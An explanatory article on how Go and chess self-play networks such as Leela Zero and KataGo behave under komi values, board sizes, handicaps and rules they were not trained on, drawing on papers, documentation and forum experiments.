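# Go and chess networks under komi values, board sizes and rules they were never trained on

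## What does it mean for a game network to meet a setting it was never trained on?

Since 2017, neural networks that learn by playing against themselves have reached superhuman strength in Go and chess. Each network learns with a particular board size, set of rules and, in Go, komi (the points that compensate White for moving second). People then want to use the network under other conditions, such as on a smaller board, in a handicap game or in a chess variant, and it is not obvious how well it will play.

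Some Go programs take the objective as part of the network's input, i.e., the compensation points (komi) and the scoring rule, so a user can change what counts as winning by changing a number. This would be an easy form of retargeting, which means changing a trained system's goal without retraining it. Other programs learned one fixed game, and their input has no place for such a number.

### Policy, value and search

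Most of these networks follow the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) defines AlphaZero's network as a function (p, v) = f(s). The network takes a position s and computes a policy p, which assigns a probability to every possible move, and a value v, which estimates the result as a number between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). In a game without draws, a value of 0.6 corresponds to an 80% chance of winning.

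The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a tree search: many short simulated lines of play, each of which starts at the current position and descends move by move until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the selection rule for KataGo, an open-source Go program. At each step the search picks the move with the largest

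V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n),

where V is the average value found so far behind that move, P its policy probability, n the number of visits it has had, and N the visits of all the alternatives together. After 100 visits, a move with probability 0.3 that has already had 20 of them gets a bonus of about 0.16, and an untried move with probability 0.001 gets about 0.01. So a bad policy can keep a good move out of the search almost entirely, while a bad value output misdirects the search even among moves that it does examine. An unfamiliar setting can damage either one.

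Training starts from random weights. The program plays both sides, and every finished game yields a result z (−1, 0 or +1), while every searched position yields a distribution π that records how the search spread its visits. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The value moves towards the actual results and the policy towards the choices of the search. The rules enter this process through the legal moves and through z, and if every training game has the same rules, nothing in the formula separates "a good position" from "a good position under these rules". Silver and colleagues applied the algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but they trained a separate network for each.

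### Komi and scoring

In Go, players place stones on the intersections of a grid and count their scores at the end. Under area scoring, as Tromp and Taylor define it in *The game of Go*, a player's score is the number of intersections her stones occupy plus the number of empty intersections that reach only her colour. Black has the advantage of moving first, so in games between equals White usually receives a fixed number of extra points, called komi. Including a half point in komi rules out ties.

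Suppose a 19x19 game ends with 184 of the 361 points for Black and 177 for White, a margin of seven. At komi 5.5 White has 182.5 and Black wins. At 6.5 Black still wins, by half a point. At 7.5 White has 184.5 and Black loses. Komi 5.5 and 6.5 are nearly the same game under area scoring. As Wu notes, one side or the other usually owns every point at the end, so the margin changes in steps of two. Black wins at both komi values with a margin of seven and loses at both with a margin of five. Readers of an experiment that changes komi should therefore check that the change had an effect.

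Territory scoring, which is customary in Japan, counts surrounded empty points and captured stones. Its result is usually within a point of the result under area scoring. In KataGo's published rules, the two are separate settings.

How much should a network's estimate move when komi moves? Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI*, offer a simple model. If α is Black's expected lead on the board in points and k is the komi, Black's winning chance is

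1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − k))),

where β says how settled the game is. Take a lead of seven points in a game that is still open, with β at 0.5 for illustration. Raising komi from 5.5 to 7.5 lowers Black's chance from 68% to 44%. Near the end, when β is around 10, the same change turns a practically certain win into a practically certain loss. Their network outputs α and β, so one evaluation gives a winning chance for every komi. They demonstrated it only on a 7x7 board.

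### One fixed game, or a mixture

Leela Zero, a volunteer project that rebuilt DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (the Go-only predecessor of AlphaZero), is the standard example of a network for one fixed game. Its documentation lists 18 input planes of 19x19 points each. Sixteen record the stones of both sides over the last eight positions, and the other two mark whose turn it is. None of the planes encodes the komi or the rules. Morandin and colleagues, who include Gian-Carlo Pascutto of the Leela Zero project, report that programs of this type train at a fixed komi of 7.5 and cannot be used at 6.5, which is also common in professional games. They add that these programs play badly in handicap games. They state these limits as background and do not measure them.

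KataGo's training games varied in komi, board size and some of the rules, and its input includes the komi and the rules in force. Wu points out that almost all the major reproductions of AlphaZero in Go had fixed these settings in the code. He varied them because he wanted a tool that amateurs could use to analyse their own games, including games with unusual komi or handicap stones.

### Three ways for a setting to be new

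In reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial), *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses "context" to mean whatever stays constant within one episode but may differ between episodes. The context can alter the reward, the starting state, the effects of actions or what the learner observes. The learner may or may not observe the context itself. KataGo's input contains most of its context, while Leela Zero's contains none.

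A new value of the objective input is the cleanest case. A komi of 20 changes only the final comparison of scores, leaving the board, the legal moves and the effect of each move as they were. Such cases seem to be rare in the field. Of the 55 test environments that the survey lists, 20 vary the reward along with other things and none varies the reward alone. The survey also notes that when the reward varies, a single policy often needs some indication of the goal to do well everywhere. A network without a komi input lacks that indication, however well it was trained.

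A new board size changes the task but not the goal. The winner still has the larger score after komi, but distances, the share of the board near an edge and the length of the game all differ. The number of possible moves rises from 362 on a 19x19 board to 442 on a 21x21 board (441 points and the pass). The survey holds the set of actions fixed, so board size fits its scheme only loosely. Chess960 is a comparable change in chess because it shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start but keeps checkmate as the goal.

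Some rules may also be impossible to express in the network's input. KataGo's developer included an input number for whether suicide (a move that removes one's own stones) is legal, but a rule that nobody anticipated has no such number. In the chess variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. An input built for ordinary chess can represent the pawns but not that goal. The program around the network may still apply the new rule correctly when it generates legal moves and scores finished games, but the network's own estimates will reflect the old rule unless the position on the board happens to reveal the difference.

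### Between, beyond and in new combinations

How far a setting lies from training matters as well as its kind. For example, a network might have trained on komi 0 to 15 in whole points on 19x19, but only on komi 7 on 9x9. For this network, a 19x19 game at komi 6.5 is interpolation, because 6.5 lies between trained values. A komi of 40, or a 25x25 board, is extrapolation. A 9x9 game at komi 12 is a third case, because the network trained on both values but never together. The survey's term for this is combinatorial interpolation.

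In the survey's ranking of expected difficulty, interpolation along an ordered scale is easiest, followed by unseen combinations that involve unordered categories, then extrapolation along an ordered scale, and finally extrapolation to a new category. Komi and board size are ordered scales. A ko rule (the rule against repeating a position) is a category, because nothing lies halfway between two versions of it, so by this ranking a ko rule absent from training should cause the most trouble. For both kinds of extrapolation, the survey argues that standard methods give no reason to expect correct behaviour at entirely unseen values, though it allows for exceptions where the architecture already embodies the right assumptions.

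Go may be such an exception, at least for board size. Silver and colleagues observe that its rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on adjacent points, which suits convolutional networks because they apply the same local filters across the whole grid. They consider chess less suitable because its rules depend on position (a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank) and its pieces act across the whole board.

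The boundary between trained and untrained settings is also rarely sharp. A komi that appeared in one of every ten thousand training games is technically within the training range, but the network may have learned little from it.

### How to tell whether play has survived

The weakest test is whether the moves are legal. A complete program always passes, because its search considers only legal moves. The test can be informative when applied to the network's raw policy output under a new movement rule, but it is no use for komi, which doesn't affect which moves are legal.

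Agreement with a strong engine is more informative and still easy to measure, by counting how often the network's first choice matches the engine's over many positions. But every disagreement counts the same, whether it costs half a point or the game. The engine also has to be reliable at the setting being tested, which is not guaranteed. A developer's post on the blog of Jane Street, where Wu worked, describes a Go problem from a 1713 collection that almost completely defeated all earlier bots the developer knew of, including KataGo, although these bots were superhuman on average.

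Matches measure strength directly, usually on the Elo scale. A lead of D points means expected odds of 10^(D/400) to one, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A precise estimate takes many games. When KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, Wu calculated a lead of 69 points, plus or minus 36. A loss of 20 points at an unfamiliar komi would be too small to detect in a match of that length.

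The choice of opponent matters even more. Suppose a network leads a weak opponent by 1,200 rating points and therefore wins 99.9% of its games. If an unfamiliar setting lowers its rating by 400 points, its win rate falls only to 99.0%, so in a hundred games it would lose one on average instead of 0.1. Against an opponent that used to be its equal, the same drop would cut its win rate from 50% to 9%. Wu's tests limit lopsided matches by pairing networks in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of winning, so that most games are between near equals.

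Lopsided settings also make strength hard to measure. If komi is so large that White always wins, two players who swap colours after each game will each score 50%, whatever their strength. A fair test therefore needs starting positions where the unusual komi gives both sides roughly equal chances. Extreme komi can also weaken play for a reason largely unrelated to novelty. According to the Jane Street post, AlphaZero-style bots play extremely poorly when far behind if they optimise only for winning, because every move then looks almost equally lost.

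For these reasons, comparing a network's own results in trained and untrained settings is not enough. The survey defines the generalisation gap as average reward in training conditions minus average reward in test conditions, and notes that a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero. It adds that the size of the gap means little when the rewards are not comparable, and results at komi 7.5 and komi 30 are hardly comparable.

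A better comparison is with a specialist network, trained or fine-tuned on the unfamiliar setting itself. The gap is the Elo difference between the two networks in a match at that setting, with the same number of visits and, ideally, equal network sizes. Any difficulty inherent in the setting affects both networks. If the specialist has had too little training, the gap will look too small.

KataGo's developer trained the existing network for another week on 28 GPUs, starting about 70% of the games from positions in the 1713 problem. The resulting specialist network handled most of the surprising moves that human analysts had found, and it proposed new ones. This suggests that the earlier failure came from the training games and not from the network's size or design. The post describes the run as informal and gives no match results. The run also involved only an unfamiliar position, with the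 rules unchanged.

When a specialist trained on the new setting is available and the starting positions are fair, match results can show whether a network's play carries over, weakens gradually or breaks. Play carries over if the gap in strength between the network and the specialist is within the match's margin of error. It weakens gradually if the gap exceeds that margin and widens as the setting moves further from training, but the network still wins most games against opponents it almost always beats in the settings it was trained on. Play breaks if the network loses most games to those same opponents. Often nobody has trained a specialist, and the available signs are cruder, such as passing early or losing large groups of stones that a far weaker player would have saved.

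The value output needs a separate check. Among positions where it gives a player a 60% chance of winning, that player should go on to win about 60% of the games. A network can fail this check and still choose good moves if the best move is the same under the training setting and the new one.

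## What happens when a network trained at a single komi is given another?

Leela Zero's input has no number for komi, but two of its 18 planes carry the same information indirectly. The stone planes separate the stones of the player to move from the opponent's, rather than black from white. One colour plane is all ones when Black is to move, and the other is all ones when White is. Colour affects the result only through komi, which is 7.5 points in every training game, so the first plane in effect indicates that the opponent receives 7.5 points, and the second that the player to move does.

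AlphaGo Zero had only one colour plane. The second plane helps the network detect the edge of the board. Convolutional filters take zeros as input beyond the edge, so the network can locate the edge from a plane full of ones but not from a plane full of zeros. With one plane, the network had this help for only one colour, which slightly favoured Black.

In training, each of these planes holds all zeros or all ones, but some users fill them with fractions to make the network play at a komi other than 7.5.

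### Komi as a fraction

Let t be the value on the "receives" plane and 1 − t the value on the "pays" plane. If the network treated these numbers as weights on the two payments, the player to move would in effect receive

t × 7.5 + (1 − t) × (−7.5) = 7.5(2t − 1)

points. Setting t to 0.5 then means no komi, and 0.75 means 3.75 points. To play at a chosen komi k, the program needs t = (1 + k/7.5)/2 in positions where White is to move, and one minus that number where Black is. For a komi of 6.5, these are about 0.93 and 0.07. The two planes still add up to 1, as they do in every training position.

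The first layer of the network responds linearly because a convolution is a weighted sum. When t is 0.5, the convolution's output lies exactly halfway between its outputs for the two trained settings. But the network then replaces negative numbers with zero and passes the result through many more layers that do the same, so the final output need not be anywhere near halfway.

### Why two trained values settle so little

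Suppose that in some position the player to move wins 40% of the time when paying 7.5 points (t = 0) and 60% when receiving them (t = 1). The functions 0.4 + 0.2t and 0.4 + 0.2t − 1.2t(1 − t) both fit these results, since the extra term in the second is zero at t = 0 and t = 1. With no komi (t = 0.5), the first gives 50% and the second gives 20%. The second is absurd, since paying nothing can't be worse than paying 7.5 points. Yet both have the same training error, and more games at komi 7.5 would not separate them. The penalty on large weights generally favours simpler functions, but nothing in training requires the winning chance to rise with the komi received.

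Suppose a game is finished and the player to move leads by m points on the board, where m is odd (as it usually is on 19x19 under area scoring) and negative if that player is behind. A player who receives 7.5 points of komi wins if m is −7 or more, and a player who gives 7.5 points wins only if m is 9 or more. So for all eight odd margins from −7 to 7, the correct answer in training is a win at t = 1 and a loss at t = 0. At zero komi, the four positive margins should be wins and the four negative ones losses, but a network that averaged its two trained answers would output 50% for all eight.

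Open positions give more reason for optimism. Among players who receive 7.5 points of komi, those who expect to lead by five points before komi win more often than those who expect to trail by five, so a network needs some graded estimate of the lead to predict results accurately. If it adds the komi to that estimate and then converts the sum into a winning chance, fractional values should work quite well. A network trained at two values can learn this method, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will.

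### Play without komi

David Wu, KataGo's developer, who posts as polytope, recalls that many Leela Zero networks gave fairly reasonable outputs for fractional values. He is describing other people's experiments and gives no figures, but a forum test from the time is consistent with his account.

In 2018 a GitHub user called alreadydone released a modified Leela Zero that could play at other komi values. The notes to *Leela Master Weight* (pangafu, 2018), a family of networks trained on human and Leela Zero games, cite alreadydone's work on using the colour planes to set komi. In *Experimental LeelaZero*, Uberdude (2018) applied the modified program to the "ear-reddening" game, which Shusaku and Gennan Inseki played without komi in the nineteenth century.

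With komi set to zero, network 153 gave Black a 60% chance of winning at the start. By its estimate, Shusaku's push in an early corner sequence lowered Black's chance by about 5 percentage points. It rated a knight's move higher, as human commentators had. Before the move that gave the game its name, the network rated a push near the top left corner highest, with Black at 57%. It gave Shusaku's actual move in the centre only one playout (a simulated line of play), and after that move Black's chance fell to 51.8%.

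None of this looks broken, but the network might well prefer a knight's move at komi 7.5 too, and Uberdude doesn't report a run at 7.5 for comparison. The opening figure of 60% is a better test of the komi setting, because Black should clearly be ahead without komi.

*Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, a reference table from a different engine, puts Black 4.8 points ahead with a 76.3% chance of winning in an even game at komi 0.5. (Under area scoring, komi 0 and 0.5 are nearly the same game.) Fitting the formula of Morandin and colleagues to those two numbers gives a β of about 0.24. At that β, a 60% chance corresponds to a lead of only 1.7 points, as if the komi were still about 3.6. Leela Zero's estimate may therefore have moved in the right direction but not far enough. This calculation is rough because engines differ in how reliably they convert a given lead into a win, and a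 less reliable engine should report a figure closer to 50%.

The test also qualifies the claim by Morandin and colleagues that programs trained at 7.5 komi cannot be used at 6.5. The claim is true of the programs as released, but the fractional setting is a workaround. Morandin's group instead trained on games that sometimes branch with a changed komi.

### Handicap games

People wanted the modified program mainly for handicap games, in which the weaker player takes Black and starts with several stones on the board. A user in the thread *Leela Master GX88 plays good 4h games against Leela 0.11* complained that a related network, GXAA, estimated its winning chance at below 1% at the start of four-stone games and easily fell into losing ladders (long forced chases across the board). The estimate was reasonable, since the reference table gives Black 99.8% or more with four stones, but bots of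 this type play badly when they are far behind.

The remedy is to give the network a false komi that gives White enough extra points to bring the estimate back into a range where it differs from move to move. In the ear-reddening game, by contrast, the input planes were set to the komi that actually applied.

Making a handicap game look even also takes the planes far outside the trained values. According to the reference table, Black leads by 47.3 points with four stones and a komi of 0.5. The formula requires a komi of 47.8 to make that game look even, so t would be about 3.7 on one plane and −2.7 on the other. For nine stones, t would be about 7.7.

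pangafu's example settings suggest that users did go this far. They are for a four-stone game and include a "bias" of 82.5, which the user should adjust until White's winning chance at the first move is 15%. The notes don't define the unit. If it is points of komi, t would be 6, and a network that responded correctly to 82.5 extra points should put White well ahead, not at 15%. On that reading the response to komi is much too weak at such values, even in a network with special training for this purpose.

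Users also tried the modified program in ten-game matches. Vargo (2018), in *LZ variable komi*, matched network 157 against two older programs, GNU Go (about 5 kyu, a weak amateur level) and Pachi (roughly 3 dan). *Handicap go with LZ variable komi* (2019) describes further matches with a newer network.

| White | Black | Handicap stones | Komi | White's wins out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero 157, modified program | GNU Go | 7 | 7.5 | 9 |
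| Leela Zero 157, modified program | GNU Go | 8 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Leela Zero 157, modified program | GNU Go | 9 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Leela Zero 157, modified program | Pachi | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Pachi | GNU Go | 9 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 2019 network, 1,600 visits | GNU Go | 9 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 2019 network, 6,400 visits | GNU Go | 9 | 0.5 | 7 |

Giving nine stones to anyone who can play at all is hard, and Vargo was impressed by the results. They look less remarkable when compared with the row for Pachi as White. Network 157 was by far the stronger player, since it could give Pachi six stones and still win more than half the time. Yet against GNU Go at nine stones it did only about as well as Pachi, and it had the easier komi. The network may have lost much of its strength at very high handicaps. The result may also be due to chance, because seven wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from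 about 35% to 93%.

The matches have other problems. Neither thread includes results for the unmodified Leela Zero under the same conditions, so the matches can't show how much the false komi helped. All four losses at eight stones were resignations, and Vargo suspected that the program had sometimes resigned too soon. In a first attempt at the 6,400-visit match, one program scored a game as a White win by 9.5 points and another scored it as a Black win by half a point. GNU Go had been using Japanese rules by default, so the table shows a repeat of the match under Chinese rules.

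Uberdude's thread contains the two most extreme reports. One poster said that the program, on very powerful hardware, had just beaten a top professional who had a four-stone handicap. Uberdude searched the usual places but could not find the game. A month later another poster linked to a handicap game played by the account LeelaZeroT on the KGS server on 1 August 2018. The poster could hardly find a move that a 10-kyu player (a weak amateur) could not have made, and pointed to clumsy shapes and inefficient play throughout. If the modified program played this game, its play broke down completely. But the poster only assumed that the account was using it, so the game is weak evidence about fractional or out-of-range komi.

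### Does a larger network do worse?

Wu also remembers that the smaller Leela Zero networks tended to behave well at fractional values, while some of the later and larger ones gave nonsense. His explanation, which he calls a total guess, is that a larger network has more freedom to fit the two trained values in some arbitrary way. Its internal activations may also differ more between those values, which would leave more room for the output to rise and fall in between.

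The first part of the guess agrees with the algebra above, since a more flexible function can include a larger bump between the endpoints. But that doesn't mean training produces one. The larger networks were also the later ones, so they differed in strength and in the games they learned from. Any of these differences could explain the pattern.

pangafu's notes make size look less decisive. They describe OZ, a series of networks with 30 blocks of layers and 256 channels, which received special training with the colour planes. The notes show how the winning chance of one of them, OZ14, varies with komi on an empty board, with one to four extra Black stones, and in an almost finished game that White wins by half a point at komi 7.5. This last position is a good test because the correct answer is known: Black leads by seven on the board, so Black should win at any komi below 7. pangafu compared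 these curves with those of GX5B, a smaller network (15 blocks, 192 channels) without the special training, and concluded that the training made a network suitable for other komi values. Here the larger network did better, though the comparison changes size and training together.

pangafu also warns that the usual training of Leela Zero and the GX series may greatly weaken play when komi is not 7.5. The GX networks are on the small side, so small size alone does not guarantee good behaviour. The same notes relay reports that GX37 and some of its successors were suitable for handicap games with alreadydone's program. The two remarks are compatible if those networks merely did better than the alternatives.

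Separating the effect of network size from that of training length would require training networks of several sizes on the same games at komi 7.5, with a few random starts for each size, and saving copies along the way. Each copy would be tested without search on a fixed set of positions as t rises from 0 to 1 in small steps. The winning chance of the player to move should never fall as t rises, and in finished positions it should cross 50% at the komi that would tie the game. If larger networks make more errors than smaller ones of equal strength and equal training, size matters. If the errors appear in late copies of every size, the length of training is the more likely cause. Matches at zero komi against a specialist network would then show whether these errors lead to lost games.

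A version of this experiment may be possible without training new networks. pangafu's E and W series have 10 and 20 blocks respectively. Both have 128 channels and learned from a mixture of 70% human-style games and 30% Leela Zero games, so running the same steps of t through both would isolate the effect of depth reasonably well. However, human games often use a komi other than 7.5, so these networks may have learned from results at several komi values while their colour planes still held only zeros and ones.

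## How does a network trained on many komi values behave at extreme ones?

KataGo's training games covered many komi values, so its network, unlike Leela Zero's, learned from direct evidence of how results change with komi. Nearly all of those games used a komi within a few points of 7.

### How often training games had an unusual komi

Wu draws the komi for each game from a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, cut off at three standard deviations and rounded to a whole or half point, which gives values from 4 to 10. In 5% of games the standard deviation is 10 instead. If the cut-off works the same way there, the komi in those games ranges from −23 (White gives Black 23 points) to 37. Under this scheme, about one game in 1,300 has a komi of exactly zero, and about one in 900 has a komi of 27 or more. The main run produced 4.2 million games, so about 3,000 of them had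 zero komi, spread over all board sizes.

Larger values occur mainly in handicap games. In 5% of games Black gets free moves at the start, up to three on 19x19, and in 90% of those games the program adds the network's own estimate of Black's advantage to the komi. Three free moves plus Black's ordinary first move make four stones, worth about 47 points. The network therefore trained on some games with a komi in the forties, but these had extra Black stones on the board to balance it, so a komi of 45 on an empty board is a new combination.

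Wu kept most games close to fair because such games are the most informative. He also measured strength only at komi 7.5. The 200-game trials that decide whether a new network replaces the old one use 7.5 as well, so a network that got worse at komi 30 would still pass.

The komi enters the network as a single number, the points received by the player to move divided by 15. A komi of 7.5 becomes 0.5 when White is to move and −0.5 when Black is. The network multiplies this number by a learned weight for each channel of its first layer and adds the result at every point of the board. At komi 37 the input is about 2.5, and at komi 200 it would be 13.3, which adds about 27 times as much to each channel as komi 7.5 does. This could push some channels below zero across the whole board. The next step replaces negative numbers with zero, so whatever those channels encoded about the stones would be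 lost.

Wu's paper doesn't mention capping the komi before it reaches the network. If the code does cap it, the network would evaluate a position identically at every komi above the cap, even if the program scored finished games with the true komi. The documented limit is on user requests to KataGo's analysis engine, which does not support komi outside −150 to 150. Even 150 is about four times the largest value in the ordinary training draw.

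One of the network's outputs is also limited to final margins of up to 421 points, the board's 361 points plus an allowance of 60 for komi. It predicts a probability for each possible margin in that range. At komi 200, a White player who owned the whole board would win by 561 points, which is outside the range. A separate output for the average margin has no such limit.

### Does the predicted lead follow the komi?

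You can test how a network responds to komi without playing any matches. Raising the komi by k points in a fixed position should lower Black's predicted lead by k.

Two forum threads report KataGo evaluations of the same position at different komi values. In *What about the komi discussion, now that KataGo is coming*, Yakago reported an early KataGo estimate for the empty board at komi 7.5, and another poster repeated it at komi zero. In *Board evaluations unbiased by komi*, hakuseki (2022) placed four Black stones on the corner points and tried four komi values in KaTrain, a program that uses KataGo to analyse games.

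| Position | Komi | Predicted lead | Black's lead with komi added back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty board, area scoring | 0 | Black 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Empty board, area scoring | 7.5 | White 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Four Black stones, territory scoring | 0 | Black 45.7 | 45.7 |
| Four Black stones, territory scoring | 46 | Black 0.9 | 46.9 |
| Four Black stones, territory scoring | 47 | Black 0.2 | 47.2 |
| Four Black stones, territory scoring | 47.5 | White 0.2 | 47.3 |

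On the empty board, 7.5 points of komi moved the lead by 10.3 points, which is 37% too much. With four stones, 47.5 points of komi moved it by 45.9, which is 3% too little.

The network may have accounted for the komi correctly in the first result, even though it looks like a failure. A reply in Yakago's thread pointed out that White has to take risks to win without komi, and loses by more when they fail. In that case, 9.1 is a fair forecast of the final margin even though Black's advantage at the start is smaller. KataGo's documentation now distinguishes *scoreLead*, the komi adjustment in points that would make the game even, from *scoreSelfplay*, the average final margin when KataGo plays itself. In the documentation's sample output, *scoreLead* is 8.2 points and *scoreSelfplay* is 10.5 for the same position. By definition, *scoreLead* should pass the consistency test exactly, but *scoreSelfplay*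 may not, because players change their style when the komi changes.

Wu's paper describes only a forecast of the final margin, so the early estimates were probably of the second kind. hakuseki's figures look more like the first kind. The two tests also used different positions and probably different networks, so the difference in their results doesn't show that KataGo improved.

Someone replied to hakuseki that estimates are most likely to be best when the win rate is near 50%, and advised querying the network repeatedly to find the komi that makes the game even. This fits how the network was trained. It also means that hakuseki tested the network under conditions where its estimates are likely to be good. Four stones with a komi of 47 is close to the compensated handicap games in Wu's training method, if later training runs kept something similar.

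Wu's paper, KataGo's documentation and these threads contain no systematic test at extreme komi. The closest they come is a prediction in *Impact of komi differences* (2020), where a poster expected KataGo's judgement to be worse at a komi of 100 in a position where Black leads by about that much, since this would be "enormously outside of KataGo's training experience". The same poster explained that KataGo accepts only whole and half points and can adjust to different values "within reason".

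### Fair komi by board size

The consistency test can't detect an error that is the same at every komi, so a network that always overrated Black by three points would pass. Detecting such an error requires positions whose true value is known, and very small boards provide some.

In *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, Wu (posting as lightvector) searched the opening position on every square board size that KataGo's 40-block network had trained on to find the komi that made the game closest to even. He compared these estimates with the probable perfect komi for smaller boards, which is the margin when neither side makes a mistake.

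| Board | Territory scoring | Area scoring | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x3 | 8 | 9 | Earlier studies |
| 4x4 | 0 | 2 | Earlier studies |
| 5x5 | 24 | 25 | Earlier studies |
| 6x6 | 3 | 4 | Earlier studies |
| 7x7 | 8 | 9 | KataGo estimate |
| 8x8 | 9 | 10 | KataGo estimate |
| 9x9 | 6 | 7 | KataGo estimate |
| 10x10 to 19x19 | 6 to 6.5 | about 6 to 7 | KataGo estimate |

The solved boards end at 6x6 and the estimates begin at 7x7, so no estimate in the table can be checked against a solved value. The 5x5 board would be an especially good test. Black takes all 25 points there, so the correct komi is far from 7, and a network that had merely learned that fair games have a komi near 7 would get it wrong. A later poster in the thread asked for KataGo's figures for 6x6 and below, but nobody replied. The 5x5 result would still be hard to interpret, because the network wasn't trained on boards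 that small.

Later analyses agree with two of the estimates. KataGo's opening books give 8 as the probable best komi for 7x7 under territory scoring, where earlier work had suggested 9. KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* lists four equally good first moves, all of which put Black seven points ahead under area scoring. However, KataGo helped find the 7x7 result, and a KataGo network fine-tuned on 9x9 produced the 9x9 book. Related networks could share the same mistakes.

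lightvector's win rates offer another check. Black's chance should never rise when komi does. On 8x8 with area scoring, it rises from 79% at komi 8 to 85% at 9.5, then drops to 50% at 10 and 1% at 10.5. He warns that estimates on small boards keep fluctuating as the search goes deeper, so the bump may come from unfinished tactics and not from the komi input. On 19x19 the curve is much smoother. All the values in his tables lie between 3.5 and 10.5, though, where training games were plentiful, and he describes the win rates as a fairly direct reflection of results in those games.

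### Putting komi in the output

Two other designs make komi part of the network's output, so one evaluation of a position covers many komi values.

In *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, Ti-Rong Wu and colleagues (2018) had the value network of their program, CGI, predict 41 win rates, one for each score handicap from −20 to 20 points. A single finished game can provide training targets for all 41, because the final margin determines who would have won at each handicap. David Wu reports that the extra targets reduced the error in predicting results and made CGI slightly stronger.

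A game's result can be misleading at other komi values because both players were aiming to win at only one. Suppose Black is 15 points ahead on the board at komi 7.5 and gives up a few points to make the win safe. The game then counts as a loss for Black at komi 14, although Black might have kept those points if they had been needed. The network has no output for komi values beyond the ends of its list.

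SAI, the design by Morandin and colleagues, instead computes Black's winning chance at any komi from the sigmoid (S-shaped) curve given in the first section, where α is Black's expected lead and β sets the steepness. Such a curve can be compared with lightvector's figures for the empty 19x19 board, which put Black's chance at 70% at komi 4.5, about 56% at 5.5 and 6.5, and 41% at 7.5. Under area scoring the win rate changes in steps of two points of komi. If each step is placed at its midpoint (4, 6 and 8), a curve with α of about 6.8 and β of about 0.30 passes through all three points almost exactly. It can't reproduce the flat stretches, so it gives 60% at komi 5.5 and 52% at 6.5, where the true figures should be nearly equal.

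At komi 50, the same curve gives Black about two chances in a million of winning, and at komi 200 about four in 10^26. To win at komi 200, Black would need 281 of the 361 points. A win that large must be very rare between equal players, but surely not as rare as the curve implies. Small errors near the middle of the curve also grow quickly towards its ends. With β at 0.24, the value that fitted the reference table in the previous section, Black's chance at komi 50 would be fifteen times higher.

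The formula returns a number for every komi because a sigmoid is defined everywhere. But results near an even game determine only the sigmoid's centre and its slope there. Its values at extreme komi follow from the choice of a sigmoid, and another curve could fit the same results but give a chance orders of magnitude different at komi 50. If β is positive, the formula does guarantee that Black's chance of winning falls as komi rises, which neither KataGo's input nor a list of separate win rates ensures.

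Morandin's group later trained a SAI network on 9x9 and reported that it played effectively both with handicap stones and with points conceded to the opponent. A program can play such games well without estimating win probabilities accurately when the game is far from even, as long as it prefers the better moves.

### When every move loses

A program can account for an extreme komi perfectly and still play badly, because once the game is practically decided, every move has nearly the same win rate. This effect is called saturation.

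On the curve fitted above, a move that wastes one point in an even game lowers the winning chance from 50% to about 43%, a drop of 0.15 on the value scale from −1 to 1. For a player who is already 30 points behind, the same mistake lowers the value by about 0.00006.

The search formula from the first section uses these differences in value to allocate visits. Suppose two moves each have a policy probability of 0.1, and after 800 visits the better one has had 80. If the other move wastes a point in an even game, it will have had about 16. At 30 points behind, both moves get 80. When all values are practically equal, the formula allocates visits in proportion to the policy probabilities, so the search adds almost nothing to the network's policy. If winning is the only goal, a move that loses by 31 points is no worse than one that loses by 30.

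KataGo therefore adds a term for the score. If x is the final margin for the player to move and B the length of the board's side, the term is

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/B),

and the search maximises the sum of this and the ordinary win-or-loss value. Wu lowered c from 0.5 to 0.3 during training. x₀ is the network's own forecast of the average margin, which the program recalculates at the start of each search. Near x₀, with c at 0.3 on a 19x19 board, a wasted point costs up to about 0.010, however far behind the player is. In the example above, the worse move would then get about 63 visits against 80 for the better one.

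Recentring on x₀ matters at extreme komi because the arctangent is almost flat far from its centre. Recentring also makes the ranking of moves less sensitive to errors in how the network accounts for komi. If the network's forecasts are all 20 points too high, x₀ is also 20 points too high and the error cancels, although errors that differ between positions would not. A KataGo network could therefore badly misestimate the lead at komi 100 and still choose sensible moves for points.

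The score term changes what the program aims for, though. A player who is 60 points behind can win only by gambling, but the flat ends of the arctangent keep the search from pursuing large, unlikely gains, so the term mostly makes KataGo lose by less. In Wu's experiments, removing the term slowed learning and spread out the visit distributions that the policy learns from, as one would expect if the search could no longer distinguish between moves in decided games. He measured the resulting strength only at komi 7.5, so the experiment gives little evidence about strength at extreme values.

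For handicap games, KataGo has another setting that makes its evaluation assume one side searches more than the other. At the maximum value of 3, it assumes the player to move has eight times as many playouts as the opponent. A strong White player who is far behind on the board then has a realistic chance against the assumed opponent, so win rates can differ between moves again. According to KataGo's documentation, changing this setting dynamically during the game has a significant effect in handicap play.

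A bad move at komi 100 is weak evidence that the network is processing the komi incorrectly. If the predicted lead still changes in line with the komi, saturation is the more likely cause of poor moves. If the predicted lead stops doing so, the network is processing the komi incorrectly, even if its moves still look reasonable.

### Kill-all Go

In kill-all Go, Black starts with many stones and tries to keep the whole board, while White tries to make a living group anywhere. One could describe this goal to KataGo as a komi near 360, since Black would then need all 361 points to win.

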